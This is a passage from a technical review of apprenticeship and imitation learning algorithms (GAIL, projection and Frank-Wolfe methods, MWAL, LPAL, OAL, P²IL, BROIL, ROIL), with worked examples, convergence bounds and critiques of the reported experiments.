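Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioral cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state, and with two versions of the gradient method of Ho and colleagues. The two versions are feature expectation matching (FEM), which allows weights of either sign, and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning (GTAL), which uses Syed and Schapire's nonnegative weights. Each demonstration had about 50 state-action pairs. Higher scores are better.

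| Task | Demonstrations | Random policy | Expert | Cloning | FEM | GTAL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 19 | 200 | 72 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Mountain Car | 4 | −200 | −99 | −133 | −99 | −144 | −101 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | −282 | 4,463 | 3,719 | 502 | 870 | 4,840 |
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
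| Hopper | 25 | 14 | 3,571 | 3,384 | 3,331 | 3,459 | 3,561 |
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Walker | 25 | 1 | 6,717 | 1,599 | 4,368 | 4,688 | 6,832 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Ant | 25 | −70 | 4,228 | 3,236 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 123 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 |

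GTAL did well on Cartpole and Hopper, reached about half the expert's score on Humanoid, and did far worse than random actions on Ant. GAIL matched or beat it in every test except Walker with four demonstrations. More demonstrations did not reliably improve GTAL's scores, so a shortage of data probably did not cause its weak results. GTAL, GAIL and FEM all used the same policy network, a TRPO step and the same amount of simulation, so the features are the most likely cause. FEM's similar scores on Humanoid fit this explanation.

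Ho and Ermon do not report which features GTAL used, or whether the true cost was a weighted sum of them with the right signs. The results therefore support their argument that fixed features are hard to choose for complicated bodies, but they do not test MWAL or LPAL. GTAL has no exact planner and does not average over rounds. According to *OpenAI's Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Code* (2017), a guide to running the published code, the evaluation scored the policy from the final iteration. Knowing the signs helps most when the expert is poor, but the experts here were policies that TRPO had trained on the true costs, so the tests gave little opportunity to show this advantage. For the larger tasks, Ho and Ermon trained only one policy per setting, so the figures do not show how much results would vary between training runs.

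### Later imitation methods

GAIL is now a baseline. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2025 survey, lists unstable training and difficulty with demonstrations that mix several styles among GAIL's weaknesses. InfoGAIL handles mixed styles by adding a variable that selects one of them. But when Arulkumaran gave six methods the same tuning budget in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, GAIL with its later improvements did consistently well, while cloning remained strong when demonstrations were plentiful.

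Newer methods need much less simulation. Ho and Ermon used 25 million state-action pairs for Hopper and 75 million for Humanoid, although they trained for a fixed number of rounds and may not have needed all that data. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) reports about 60,000 and 90,000 steps for a method that learns a model of the environment, compared with 210,000 and 220,000 for OPT-AIL, a model-free method from 2024. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) names FILTER, PPIL and HyPE as the previous state of the art and introduces CoPT-AIL, which trains both the policy and the reward before adversarial training begins. Some of these methods also have proven convergence rates.

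*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* returns to an approach close to FEM. It removes the adversary and uses policy gradients to directly reduce the gap between the learner's features and the expert's.

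## Faster convergence, learning while acting, and larger linear programs (2019 to 2026)

GAIL scaled to larger problems by giving up exact planning and MWAL's guarantee. Other researchers kept a guarantee and tried to reduce the computation it required, by cutting the number of rounds (which grows as 1/ε² for MWAL), the planning in each round, or the size of LPAL's linear program. However, several of their methods let the weights take either sign, which means the learner can't outperform the expert.

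### The projection algorithm as Frank-Wolfe optimisation

The feature expectations of all mixed policies form a convex polytope whose corners belong to deterministic policies. If the adversary may choose any weight vector of length at most 1, the learner's worst margin is minus the distance between its feature expectations μ and the expert's, so its task is to

minimise h(μ) = ½‖μ − μ_E‖² over the polytope.

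Finding the closest point directly would require a list of the polytope's corners, of which there can be |A|^|S|. The Frank-Wolfe method doesn't need this list. It computes the gradient of h at the current point μ̄, finds the point of the polytope furthest in the opposite direction, and moves towards that point. The gradient is μ̄ − μ_E, so finding that point means maximising (μ_E − μ̄)·μ(π), which is ordinary planning with reward weights μ_E − μ̄. Zahavy and colleagues showed in their 2019 paper on the method that these are the steps of the projection algorithm, which doesn't project anything onto the polytope despite its name.

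The standard theory of Frank-Wolfe bounds h after t rounds by 2k/((1−γ)²(t+1)), so reaching a distance of ε takes at most about 4k/(ε(1−γ))² rounds. With ten features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this bound is about 4,000 rounds, compared with 6,900 from Abbeel and Ng's proof.

The dependence on 1/ε² remains, and the car example shows why. Suppose the expert takes a on half of all runs and b on the other half, so that μ_E = (6, 6), and the algorithm starts from c at (3, 3). The target lies on the edge between a and b. The algorithm alternates between moving towards a and towards b, but some probability stays on c, which the expert never takes. Each move reduces that probability by a fraction, and the fraction shrinks as the moves get shorter. After 100 rounds, c still has a probability of almost 7% and the distance to the expert is 0.28. Reaching 0.1 takes about 800 rounds, and reaching 0.01 takes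 about 80,000.

Zahavy and colleagues fix this with away steps, which Wolfe proposed in 1970. In each round the algorithm also looks for the policy in its current mixture that scores worst under the current weights. It can then move directly away from that policy, taking probability off it and sharing it among the others. It chooses whichever of the two moves makes h fall more steeply. In the car example this gives the following distances:

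| Round | Projection algorithm | With away steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.39 | 3.39 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 1.03 | 0.0004 |

The fifth and seventh rounds are away steps from c.

Plain Frank-Wolfe can also converge quickly, but only under conditions that apprenticeship learning doesn't meet. One is that the target lies in the interior of the region, whereas an optimal expert lies on the boundary and an estimate from demonstrations may fall outside. Another is that the region is curved everywhere, and a polytope has flat sides. Away steps require only a polytope and an objective that is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards in every direction), and h is both. After t rounds, h is at most e^(−ρt) times its starting value, where

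ρ = (1−γ)²C²/(8k).

At this linear rate, each round removes at least a fixed fraction of the error, so the number of rounds grows with ln(1/ε) instead of 1/ε².

The constant C is the polytope's facial distance, which is the smallest distance between any corner, edge or side and the region spanned by the remaining corners. In the car example C is 4.24, the distance from c to the line between a and b, and the theorem guarantees a tenfold reduction in distance about every 410 rounds. But a polytope with a huge number of corners may have some that nearly touch an opposite side, making C small. With ten features, γ = 0.9 and C = 0.1, a tenfold reduction could take 3.7 million rounds. Zahavy and colleagues leave open how C depends on the MDP, so a user can't tell in advance at what precision the faster rate becomes an advantage.

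They compared the two versions on a 5 × 5 grid and in a three-lane driving simulator, with ten runs of each. They planned with Q-learning and estimated feature expectations from simulated runs. The version with away steps did clearly better in both settings, and its advantage grew with more computation for planning and estimation, which brings the algorithms closer to the theory.

When the learner's feature expectations can only be estimated from a simulator, a stochastic version of Frank-Wolfe has the same bound on the number of rounds as the plain version, but the number of simulated runs per round must grow with the square of the round number. For the 4,000 rounds above, the formula gives about 21 million runs in total.

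### What regret can and cannot achieve

Zahavy and colleagues write that methods like MWAL cannot reach error ε in fewer than on the order of 1/ε² rounds. MWAL's proof depends on the average regret of the weights, which can't fall faster than 1/√T over T rounds against arbitrary losses. MWAL also never removes a policy from its mixture, so a bad policy from an early round keeps its probability of 1/T, while an away step can reduce it to 0.

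This limits what a general regret bound can prove, but the losses in apprenticeship learning aren't arbitrary, because they come from a learner that plays best responses. In their 2021 paper on convex MDPs, Zahavy and colleagues point out that the projection algorithm chooses its weights by follow-the-leader, which picks the best weights against the average of all the policies so far. When the objective is strongly convex, the regret of this rule can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds, or not at all.

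The linear convergence rate holds for weights in a symmetric ball. With nonnegative weights that add up to 1, the learner minimises its largest shortfall on any feature. This function is piecewise linear, with kinks, so the theorem doesn't apply. If the linear program fits in memory, LPAL already solves this problem with computation that grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

The 2021 paper also covers the support-vector version of Abbeel and Ng's method. After each round, this Frank-Wolfe variant finds the best mixture of all the policies found so far. In the car example, it would reach the expert after two rounds. Zahavy and colleagues say Abbeel and Ng had observed that it converges faster, but in Abbeel and Ng's tests the projection version was slightly faster.

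### Apprenticeship learning as a convex objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a linear function of the occupancy measure x, whereas a convex MDP minimises a convex function f(x). Apprenticeship learning is one case, where f measures the distance from the expert. Another is pure exploration, where f is the negative entropy of x and the agent tries to spread its visits as evenly as possible.

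A convex function can be written as a maximum of linear ones:

f(x) = max over λ of [λ·x − f*(λ)],

where f*(λ) is the largest value of λ·x − f(x) over all x. The vector λ contains a cost for each state-action pair. Minimising f is therefore a game between a policy and a cost function, and for any fixed λ the policy's side is ordinary planning with reward −λ. If both sides choose by rules with low regret, the average occupancy measure comes within the sum of their two average regrets of the best possible f. Different pairs of rules give familiar methods:

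| Rule for the costs | Rule for the policy | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the leader | Best response | Projection algorithm |
| Mirror descent | Best response | MWAL |
| Mirror descent | One learning step | Online Apprenticeship Learning |
| Follow the leader | One learning step | GAIL |

Mirror descent updates the costs by taking a small step in the direction of the gradient, using a measure of distance suited to the set the costs belong to. If that set consists of probability distributions, one such measure makes mirror descent the same as multiplicative weights.

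When f is a distance from the expert in any norm, the allowed costs form a symmetric ball, but the framework doesn't require this symmetry. The largest shortfall, maxᵢ[μ_E,ᵢ − μᵢ(x)], is also convex in x. It restricts the costs to −Σ wᵢφᵢ, where the weights w are nonnegative and sum to 1, and it is negative when the learner beats the expert on every feature. A designer who knows the signs of the feature weights can therefore use the same algorithms with this f.

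Zahavy and colleagues prove that some convex objectives cannot be reduced to maximizing a single reward function. Every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, but maximizing entropy may require a random one. The algorithm must therefore keep changing the reward during learning and average the results.

They also compare how many samples the agent needs if it plans fully in every round or takes only a single learning step. If the regret of the costs falls as 1/√T, near-optimal planning takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples in total, while one step per round of a suitable reinforcement learning algorithm takes on the order of 1/ε². Both figures assume that the rule for updating the costs has access to the agent's exact visit frequency for each state-action pair, which in practice has to be estimated.

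### Learning while acting

A car that learns on the road has no model of the traffic and pays for its mistakes as it makes them. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, add up these mistakes. Their agent acts for K episodes of H steps each, has N demonstrations, and doesn't know the transition probabilities. Its regret is

max over c of Σₖ [cost of πₖ under c − cost of π_E under c],

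where πₖ is its policy in episode k. After each episode, the algorithm (OAL) does the following:

1. It updates its estimate of the transition probabilities.
2. It computes Q(s, a), the expected remaining cost of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, with a discount on pairs it has rarely tried.
3. It multiplies the probability of each action by e^(−tQ(s,a)), where t is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
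4. It raises the cost of pairs that it visits more often than the expert, lowers the cost of pairs that it visits less often, and keeps every cost between 0 and 1.

Step 2 evaluates the current policy without searching for the best one, so no round requires solving a full planning problem. Step 3 applies multiplicative weights again, this time to the actions in each state.

Costs between 0 and 1 are equivalent to costs between −½ and ½, because the learner and the expert both take H actions per episode and subtracting ½ from every cost changes their totals equally. Such costs therefore don't act as weights with a known sign. The worst-case difference between the two totals is the sum of the learner's excess visits over the state-action pairs it visits more often than the expert. This difference is 0 if the learner visits every pair exactly as often as the expert, and positive otherwise. The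 learner can therefore match the expert but can't do better than the expert under every allowed cost.

Leaving out logarithms, Shani and colleagues prove that with high probability the regret is at most of order

√(H⁴|S|²|A|K) + K√(H³|S||A|/N).

When both terms are divided by K, the first falls towards 0 as the agent gains experience. The second doesn't change, because it reflects the difference between the expert and a finite set of demonstrations. In a problem with two states, two actions and 32 steps, ignoring constants, it takes about 820,000 episodes to bring the first term down to an average of 3.2 per episode, a tenth of the highest possible cost, and about 12,800 demonstrations to do the same for the second. The bound applies to the total over all episodes, so it allows a few very bad ones early on.

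The discount in step 2 encourages exploration, which can help when there are few demonstrations, because the data may not be enough to estimate the transition probabilities even where the expert goes. Abbeel and Ng argued in 2005 that an agent following an expert needn't explore, but their result requires on the order of 1/ε³ demonstrations. Syed and Schapire's sketch for unknown environments discouraged exploration instead, by sending every unfamiliar action to a dead state.

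Shani and colleagues tested exploration on a chain with two states and 32 steps. One action usually keeps the agent in the first state, and the other moves it permanently to the second. The expert always takes the first action. Average regret over 400 runs was lower with the discount for every number of demonstrations they tried. Starting from a cloned policy also helped, although cloning alone was enough when there were many demonstrations.

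For continuous control, they replaced the tables with neural networks and gave each learner ten demonstrations. They report in the experiments section that OAL outperformed GAIL, but in the introduction they describe the two as comparable. Surprisingly, a cost function that was linear in the state features did almost as well as a neural network, which weakens Ho and Ermon's argument that fixed features are too restrictive. Other parts of Ho and Ermon's game-theoretic baseline, such as its policy optimiser, may also have contributed to its poor results. All three learners in the newer tests did much better with an optimiser that reuses old data than with TRPO, which supports this explanation.

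The introduction to the OAL paper swaps the credit for two older methods, attributing MWAL to Abbeel and Ng, and the projection algorithm to Syed, Bowling and Schapire. A later section attributes both correctly.

### Long-run averages instead of discounting

Discounting suits tasks where early rewards matter more, but designers of lifts or climate control usually care about the average reward over a long run. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) adapts MWAL to average reward. It keeps the nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so the learner can still beat the expert.

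A feature expectation is now the average of the feature over the states the expert visits in the long run. The usual way to sample such a state is to let the expert run until its starting point no longer matters. The learner doesn't know how many steps this takes, a number called the mixing time. Suppose an expert's behaviour produces a chain with two states, left and right. From the right it always moves left, and from the left it stays or moves right with equal probability. In the long run it spends two thirds of its time on the left. But if it starts on the right, the probability that it is on the left is 0.5 after two steps and 0.625 after four.

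Zahavy and colleagues use a technique from 1996 called coupling from the past. It treats the process as if it had been running forever and asks where it is now:

1. Draw a random next state for every state, to represent the last step before the present.
2. If all starting states lead to the same present state, return that state.
3. Otherwise, draw another set of moves for the step before, put it in front of the moves already drawn, and check again.

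Once every starting state leads to the same place, earlier steps make no difference, so the result is an exact sample from the long-run distribution. Running forwards from both states until they meet would not work, because in this example they can only meet on the left.

With m = 18 ln(2k/δ)/ε² such samples and T = 144 ln k/ε² rounds, the learner's average reward is at least the expert's plus v* − ε, with probability at least 1−δ. For ten features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 10,800 samples and 33,200 rounds. Neither formula contains the mixing time, but each sample takes a number of steps of order |S| times the mixing time. The expert must also be willing to act from any state.

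A second version replaces these samples with two demonstrations in every round, both starting from a state that the learner's policy visits in the long run. The expert acts throughout the first demonstration. In the second, the learner chooses the first action and the expert then takes over. Once both runs are in the same state, the difference between their feature totals is an unbiased estimate of the learner's gain. This avoids starting the expert from every state, but the expert must remain available throughout training. Both versions still require known transition probabilities and compute an optimal policy in each round.

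### Compressing the linear program

Kamoutsi and colleagues reduce the size of LPAL by turning its flow constraints into part of the game. In the notation of the exact program, the learner chooses x and the adversary chooses w and v in

max over x of min over w, v of

Σᵢ wᵢ[Σ φᵢ(s, a)x(s, a) − μ_E,ᵢ]

+ Σₛ v(s)[α(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′)P(s | s′, a′) − Σₐ x(s, a)].

The last bracket is the amount by which x violates the flow constraint in state s. If it isn't 0, the adversary can choose v(s) to penalize the learner. The learner may therefore consider vectors that aren't occupancy measures, but the penalty gives it a reason to end with one that is. The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1.

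The game still has a number for every state and every pair. Kamoutsi and colleagues restrict x to mixtures of n fixed distributions over state-action pairs, and v to combinations of a few fixed functions. A highway problem with 50 million pairs might then have a few hundred unknowns. They solve the smaller game by stochastic mirror descent, which estimates each gradient from a handful of random draws:

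1. Pick one of the n distributions at random, draw a state-action pair from it, ask a simulator for the next state, and adjust that distribution's share of the mixture.
2. Draw a starting state and a transition from the current mixture, and adjust v.
3. Draw a pair from the current mixture, compare its features with the expert's averages, and adjust w.

At the end, the algorithm averages the mixtures from all the steps and reads off a policy in the same way as LPAL.

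The number of steps is of order n/((1−γ)ε)² for small ε, and the number of demonstrations with k features is 8 ln(4k/δ)/ε², where ε is measured after multiplying every value by 1−γ. Neither number depends on the number of states. With ten features, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, about 5,350 demonstrations of 30 steps are enough. The learner's value is then at least the expert's plus v* − ε, minus an approximation error.

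That last error can easily be larger than v*. It is at most 2/(1−γ) times the sum of two terms. The first is the distance from the best occupancy measure to the nearest mixture, multiplied by a constant of at least 2. The second is the error in approximating a value function. With γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.01 and an approximation error of 0.01 allow a loss of 0.6, while the car example's margin of 3 is only 0.3 on this scale.

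The fixed functions must also approximate the value functions of whatever policy the algorithm produces, and the designer can't know that policy beforehand. Kamoutsi and colleagues weaken this requirement with a coherence assumption, under which any violation of the original flow constraints also violates the compressed ones. They note that the assumption holds if the table of fixed functions, with one row per state, has orthonormal rows. But such a table needs at least as many functions as states, which would undo the compression.

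Choosing the n distributions is harder still, because they determine which policies the learner can represent. Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest taking them from simple heuristics or from several easily obtained, suboptimal experts, and letting the algorithm improve on them. Mixtures of real occupancy measures always satisfy the flow constraints, so the learner would then only have to find the best random mixture of those policies. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any state-action pair, and Kamoutsi and colleagues tested it only on a small problem.

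### Proximal point imitation learning

In *Proximal Point Imitation Learning*, Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues (2022) removed the coherence assumption and the need for a simulator that can start from any state. Their method, P²IL, allows weights that are nonnegative and sum to 1, or weights in a symmetric ball.

In each round, P²IL computes the x that minimises its worst-case excess cost over the expert plus a penalty for moving away from the previous x. MWAL updates the weights in response to the policy it has just computed, so the weights are one step behind. P²IL instead uses the worst weights for each candidate x, as IM-TRPO did for neural networks. Because the problem is convex in x, Viano and colleagues can convert it into a single smooth maximisation over the weights and a Q function. P²IL then updates the policy as OAL does, multiplying each action's probability by e^(−ηQ(s,a)), where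 η is a step size.

If every round's maximisation were exact, the error after T rounds would fall as 1/T, so reaching an error of ε would take about 1/ε rounds, even with nonnegative weights. In practice each maximisation relies on samples, and the resulting errors add up. Viano and colleagues show that it is enough to have on the order of 1/ε rounds, 1/ε² demonstrations and 1/ε⁵ observed transitions. The table compares these requirements with those of the other two methods that work without known transition probabilities. It shows only how the requirements grow as ε shrinks, because the three papers measure ε on different scales.

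| Method | Weights or costs | Access to the environment | Interactions | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAL | Symmetric | Ordinary episodes | H⁴\|S\|²\|A\|/ε² | H³\|S\|\|A\|/ε² |
| Kamoutsi and colleagues | Nonnegative, sum to 1 | Simulator that starts anywhere | n/((1−γ)ε)² | ln(k)/ε² |
| P²IL | Either | Runs of the current policy | 1/ε⁵ | ln(k)/ε² |

Reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many interactions with either of the first two methods and 100,000 times as many with P²IL. The bound for P²IL also covers only the learner's shortfall from the expert. It has no term for v*, although the objective with nonnegative weights rewards a margin over the expert.

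The theory behind P²IL makes two assumptions. The first is that the MDP is linear, meaning that the next-state distribution is a mixture of k fixed distributions, weighted by the features of the current state-action pair. The features therefore have to describe how the environment works as well as what matters to the expert. In driving, for example, speed and safety alone are unlikely to determine where every car on the road goes next. Giving each state-action pair its own feature always satisfies the assumption, but makes k enormous.

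The other assumption is that every policy during learning explores all directions of the feature space by at least some minimum amount, which appears in the denominator of the bound. In the one-state car example, with one feature per action, this amount can't exceed the smallest action probability. The maximin policy never takes action c, so the bound weakens as the learner approaches that policy.

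In tests on small problems that needed no approximation, P²IL did better than GAIL and two other imitation methods, AIRL and IQ-Learn. With neural networks, it did well on two simple control tasks, but not as well as IQ-Learn. It reached the expert's level in the Atari game Pong with 200,000 state-action pairs from the expert. It also reached the expert's level in four simulated locomotion tasks, where the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm approximated the policy update.

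P²IL also returns its final weights, and Viano and colleagues tested whether they were useful in a changed environment. They trained it on a grid and then swapped the effects of the actions, so that "down" moved the agent left and "up" moved it right, and vice versa. The expert's policy and the learned imitation both failed on the new grid, but planning again with the recovered costs gave an optimal policy. Viano and colleagues do not expect this to work in general, because many cost functions can explain the same behaviour in one environment but recommend different behaviour in another.

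## Doubts about the worst case and about the data from the expert (2018 to 2026)

The faster methods keep two properties of the original game. The adversary may choose any allowed weights, even ones the demonstrations make implausible, and the learner uses only the average total of each feature from the demonstrations. Since 2018, several papers have argued that the adversary's freedom makes the learner too cautious and that relying on these averages makes it depend on how the data were collected. Others object that when the expert is suboptimal, too many reward functions and policies fit the demonstrations.

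### Weights that contradict the demonstrations

Suppose the expert in the car example always takes a, the fast action. The adversary can still put all the weight on safety, although a is then the worst of the three actions and nobody who cared only about safety would drive that way. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, rule out such weights. They assume that the expert is within ε of optimal and call w consistent if

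w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) − ε for every policy π.

The learner then maximises its smallest value, w·μ(ψ), over the consistent weights.

They illustrate the difference from apprenticeship learning with two routes across a grid:

| | Value under the first reward | Value under the second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Top route (the expert's) | 100 | 70 |
| Bottom route | 90 | 90 |

Apprenticeship learning returns the top route, because the bottom one is 10 worse than the expert under the first reward. With ε = 25, both rewards are consistent, and the method of Huang and colleagues returns the bottom route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70.

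Setting ε = 25 rules out no weights, so this example doesn't show the benefit of ruling them out. The answer changes only because the objective no longer subtracts the expert's value, and MWAL without an expert would also choose the bottom route. As with that version of MWAL, the learner can then do worse than the expert. If the car's expert always takes a and the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, only weights that put at least ½ − ε/16 on speed are consistent. For any positive ε, the best policy under the new objective is still to take a and b equally often.

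A designer could instead keep the expert's term and restrict only the weights. The game value could not fall, because the adversary would have fewer choices. It also could not exceed ε, because no policy beats the expert by more than ε under consistent weights. If the expert is nearly optimal, ruling out weights therefore adds little to the guaranteed margin.

Dropping the expert's term does help when the learner must act in a new environment. The expert's feature totals come from the environment where the demonstrations took place, and there may be no policy that can reach them in the new one. The consistent weights still apply as long as the features are the same. The learner can also combine experts from different environments by requiring the weights to be consistent with every expert.

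Multiplicative weights suits the original game because the adversary has only k pure strategies, one for each feature. The set of consistent weights can have exponentially many corners, and the algorithm would need a number for each. Huang and colleagues use follow-the-perturbed-leader instead. In each round:

1. The learner adds up all the earlier weight vectors, adds random noise, and plans for the result.
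2. The adversary adds up the learner's earlier feature expectations, adds random noise, and finds the consistent weights that give the lowest value.

In the second step, the algorithm tests whether a weight vector is consistent by computing an optimal policy for those weights and checking whether that policy beats the expert by more than ε. If it does, the policy supplies an inequality that excludes the weights.

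After T rounds, a lottery over the policies is within

k²(6 + 4√ln(1/ξ))/√T

of the best guarantee with probability at least 1 − 2ξ. With ten features and 95% confidence, an error of 1 takes about 1.9 million rounds, even with each feature total scaled to at most 1. MWAL's bound grows with ln k, whereas this one grows with k⁴. In practice, a 50 × 50 grid with 25 features appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took 55 minutes on a desktop computer.

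In the main test, the expert crossed a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, and the learner then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid with a fifth type that the expert had never encountered. The learner avoided the new terrain completely when its moves were reliable and crossed it occasionally when 10% of them were random. The baseline, which gave the new terrain a random negative reward, often drove through it. This baseline is weak, and the test included no apprenticeship-learning method for comparison.

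A second experiment shows that this caution can make the learner miss out on reward. The learner had to balance a pole on a cart moving along a track with two marked regions, whose effects were unknown. An expert who had seen only the harmful region avoided it, and a learner with that expert's data stayed out of both regions. The other region gave a bonus of 2 per step, but the learner began to use it only after receiving data from a second expert, who had practised there.

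### Weighing rewards by their probability

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (BROIL) replaces the set of allowed weights with a probability distribution over them. It argues that a designer should be able to choose the degree of caution, because an autonomous car should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, while a vacuuming robot need not be so careful about an unfamiliar pattern on the floor.

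The method measures risk by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction q of cases. If ψ is the learner's margin over the expert under a randomly drawn reward, BROIL maximises

λ·(mean of ψ) + (1−λ)·(mean of ψ over the worst fraction q),

where λ = 1 ignores risk and λ = 0 considers only the bad cases. (A second version uses the learner's own value instead of the margin.)

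With N sampled weight vectors wⱼ that have probabilities pⱼ, this is a linear program over occupancy measures:

maximise λ Σ pⱼψⱼ + (1−λ)(σ − Σ pⱼzⱼ/q) over x, σ and z

subject to

ψⱼ = wⱼ·(μ(x) − μ̂_E) for every sample j,

zⱼ ≥ σ − ψⱼ and zⱼ ≥ 0 for every sample j,

and the Bellman flow constraints on x.

Here σ is a threshold that separates the worst cases from the rest, and zⱼ is the amount by which sample j falls below it. The objective is exactly LPAL's when λ = 0, q = 1/k, and there are k samples, each with probability 1/k and all its weight on a different feature.

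In the car example, suppose the expert always takes c, and the designer believes that the weight on speed is ¾ with probability 90% and 0 with probability 10%. With q = 10%, the margins over the expert are:

| Policy | Weight ¾ on speed | Weight 0 on speed | Mean | Mean of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b equally often | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Always a | 5 | −1 | 4.4 | −1 |

BROIL takes a and b equally often if λ is below about 0.74 and always takes a if λ is higher. If the second possibility has a probability of only 1%, the worst tenth of cases consists mostly of the first, so always taking a averages 4.4 over that tenth. BROIL then always takes a, even with λ = 0. LPAL takes a and b equally often whatever the probabilities are.

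A comparison of BROIL and LPAL used a small grid of red and white cells. The single demonstration reached the exit through white cells only, so it gave little evidence about how bad red cells were or what to do in the top right corner. The comparison used 2,000 weight vectors drawn from the posterior distribution (the probabilities after seeing the demonstration) and set q to 5%. BROIL with the expert's term and λ = 0 avoided red cells, and with a larger λ it took a shortcut through them. LPAL also avoided red cells, but moved so randomly that it did not always reach the exit quickly. BROIL had a higher mean and a higher CVaR than LPAL.

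That comparison has two weaknesses. The policies were scored on the same posterior that BROIL optimised, which gave BROIL a large advantage. The comparison also let LPAL's weights take either sign, so LPAL tried to match the expert's number of white cells. If the designer had entered both colours as costs, the original program would have counted a shorter route through white cells as a gain.

The paper's appendix makes three criticisms of LPAL:

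- It requires the designer to know the signs of the weights.
- It needs a very accurate estimate of the expert's feature expectations.
- Its adversary may choose a reward that completely contradicts the demonstrations.

The second applies equally to the version of BROIL in this comparison, which subtracts the same estimate. The third is correct, but avoiding the problem requires an assumption about how the expert behaves.

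BROIL's posterior assumes that the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the best total reward obtainable after that action and β = 10 in the experiments. A bad expert can make this posterior badly wrong. Suppose the car's expert always takes c, and the weight vector has length 1 with entries of either sign. The model gives c a probability of 0.7% if speed and safety are equally good, and 97% if they are equally bad. Each observed choice of c therefore multiplies the odds that they are bad rather than good by about 136, so more data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

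A designer could prevent this by ruling out negative weights, but that requires the same knowledge of signs as MWAL. Huang and colleagues also have to assume a value of ε, so they lose the protection of Syed and Schapire's guarantee, which requires no model of the expert and holds even when the expert is bad. The expert who always takes c is at least 3 short of optimal under every nonnegative weight vector, so with ε = 2 no allowed weights would be consistent with that expert's behavior.

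The posterior also takes a lot of computation, because each proposed weight vector requires solving an MDP. Once the samples are available, the linear program is manageable, and solving one for a 60 × 60 grid took about two minutes on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) derives a policy gradient for the same objective, for problems with continuous states or unknown transition probabilities.

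### Demonstrations that misrepresent the expert's visits

MWAL and LPAL assume that the demonstrations are runs of the expert, drawn from the same starting distribution as the learner's. A teacher may instead show only the difficult situations, or a dataset may consist of separate state-action pairs. The average features in the data are then a poor estimate of μ_E, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that LPAL can fail for this reason even when the data include the expert's action in every state.

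Their example has two states. In state 1, the expert's action usually keeps the agent there and occasionally moves it to state 2, from which it never returns. Another action moves the agent to state 2 at once. The dataset contains one demonstration of the expert's action in each state, so the estimate assigns half the visits to each state, although the expert spends nearly all its time in state 1.

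In the following figures, the agent starts in state 1, γ = 0.9, each state-action pair has its own feature, and the expert's action moves the agent out of state 1 with probability 1%. The figures come from the flow constraints because the formula that Doko and colleagues print for the expert's visits gives a negative number in this case.

| | Stay in state 1 | Leave state 1 | Remain in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
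| Expert | 9.17 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Estimate from the data | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| LPAL, weights of either sign | 5.00 | 0.46 | 4.54 |
| LPAL, nonnegative weights | 4.76 | 0.48 | 4.76 |

(The first column counts the expert's action in state 1, including the times it fails to keep the agent there.)

Doko and colleagues analyse the version that allows weights of either sign and call its difference from the original superficial. The difference greatly affects whether the learner can beat the expert, but they are right that it changes little here. With nonnegative weights, LPAL still takes an action to leave state 1 on about one step in eleven, which the expert never does. If only the expert's action in state 1 earns a reward, the expert earns 9.17 and the learner 4.76.

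This doesn't contradict LPAL's guarantee, which allows for twice the largest error in the estimates, because one estimate is off by 4.17. The original program's optimal value, B = −0.24, also shows that the estimates are wrong, since B can't be negative if they are exact. At least one must be off by 0.24 or more. That is far below the actual error of 4.17, and in other cases B might not be negative even when the estimates are wrong.

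The estimate is simple to correct if the data cover every state and the expert is deterministic, because the demonstrations then reveal the expert's whole policy. Since LPAL already requires the transition probabilities, the designer can calculate the expert's visits from the flow constraints instead of counting them in the data. In the example, the number n of visits to state 1 satisfies n = 1 + 0.9·0.99·n, which gives 9.17. With the corrected estimate, LPAL returns the expert's policy, because the visits add up to 10 for every policy and the learner can't increase its visits to one state-action pair without reducing its visits to another.

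ROIL (Robust Offline Imitation Learning) handles the harder case in which some states are missing. It considers every policy that takes the expert's action in each demonstrated state and looks for the one with the smallest worst-case loss:

min over π of max over π′ of max over w of w·(μ(π′) − μ(π)),

where π and π′ are both consistent with the data, and π′ stands for what the expert might be doing. The weights may have either sign, and their absolute values add up to at most 1.

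This objective reduces to linear programs because the adversary can always do its worst by putting a weight of 1 or −1 on a single feature:

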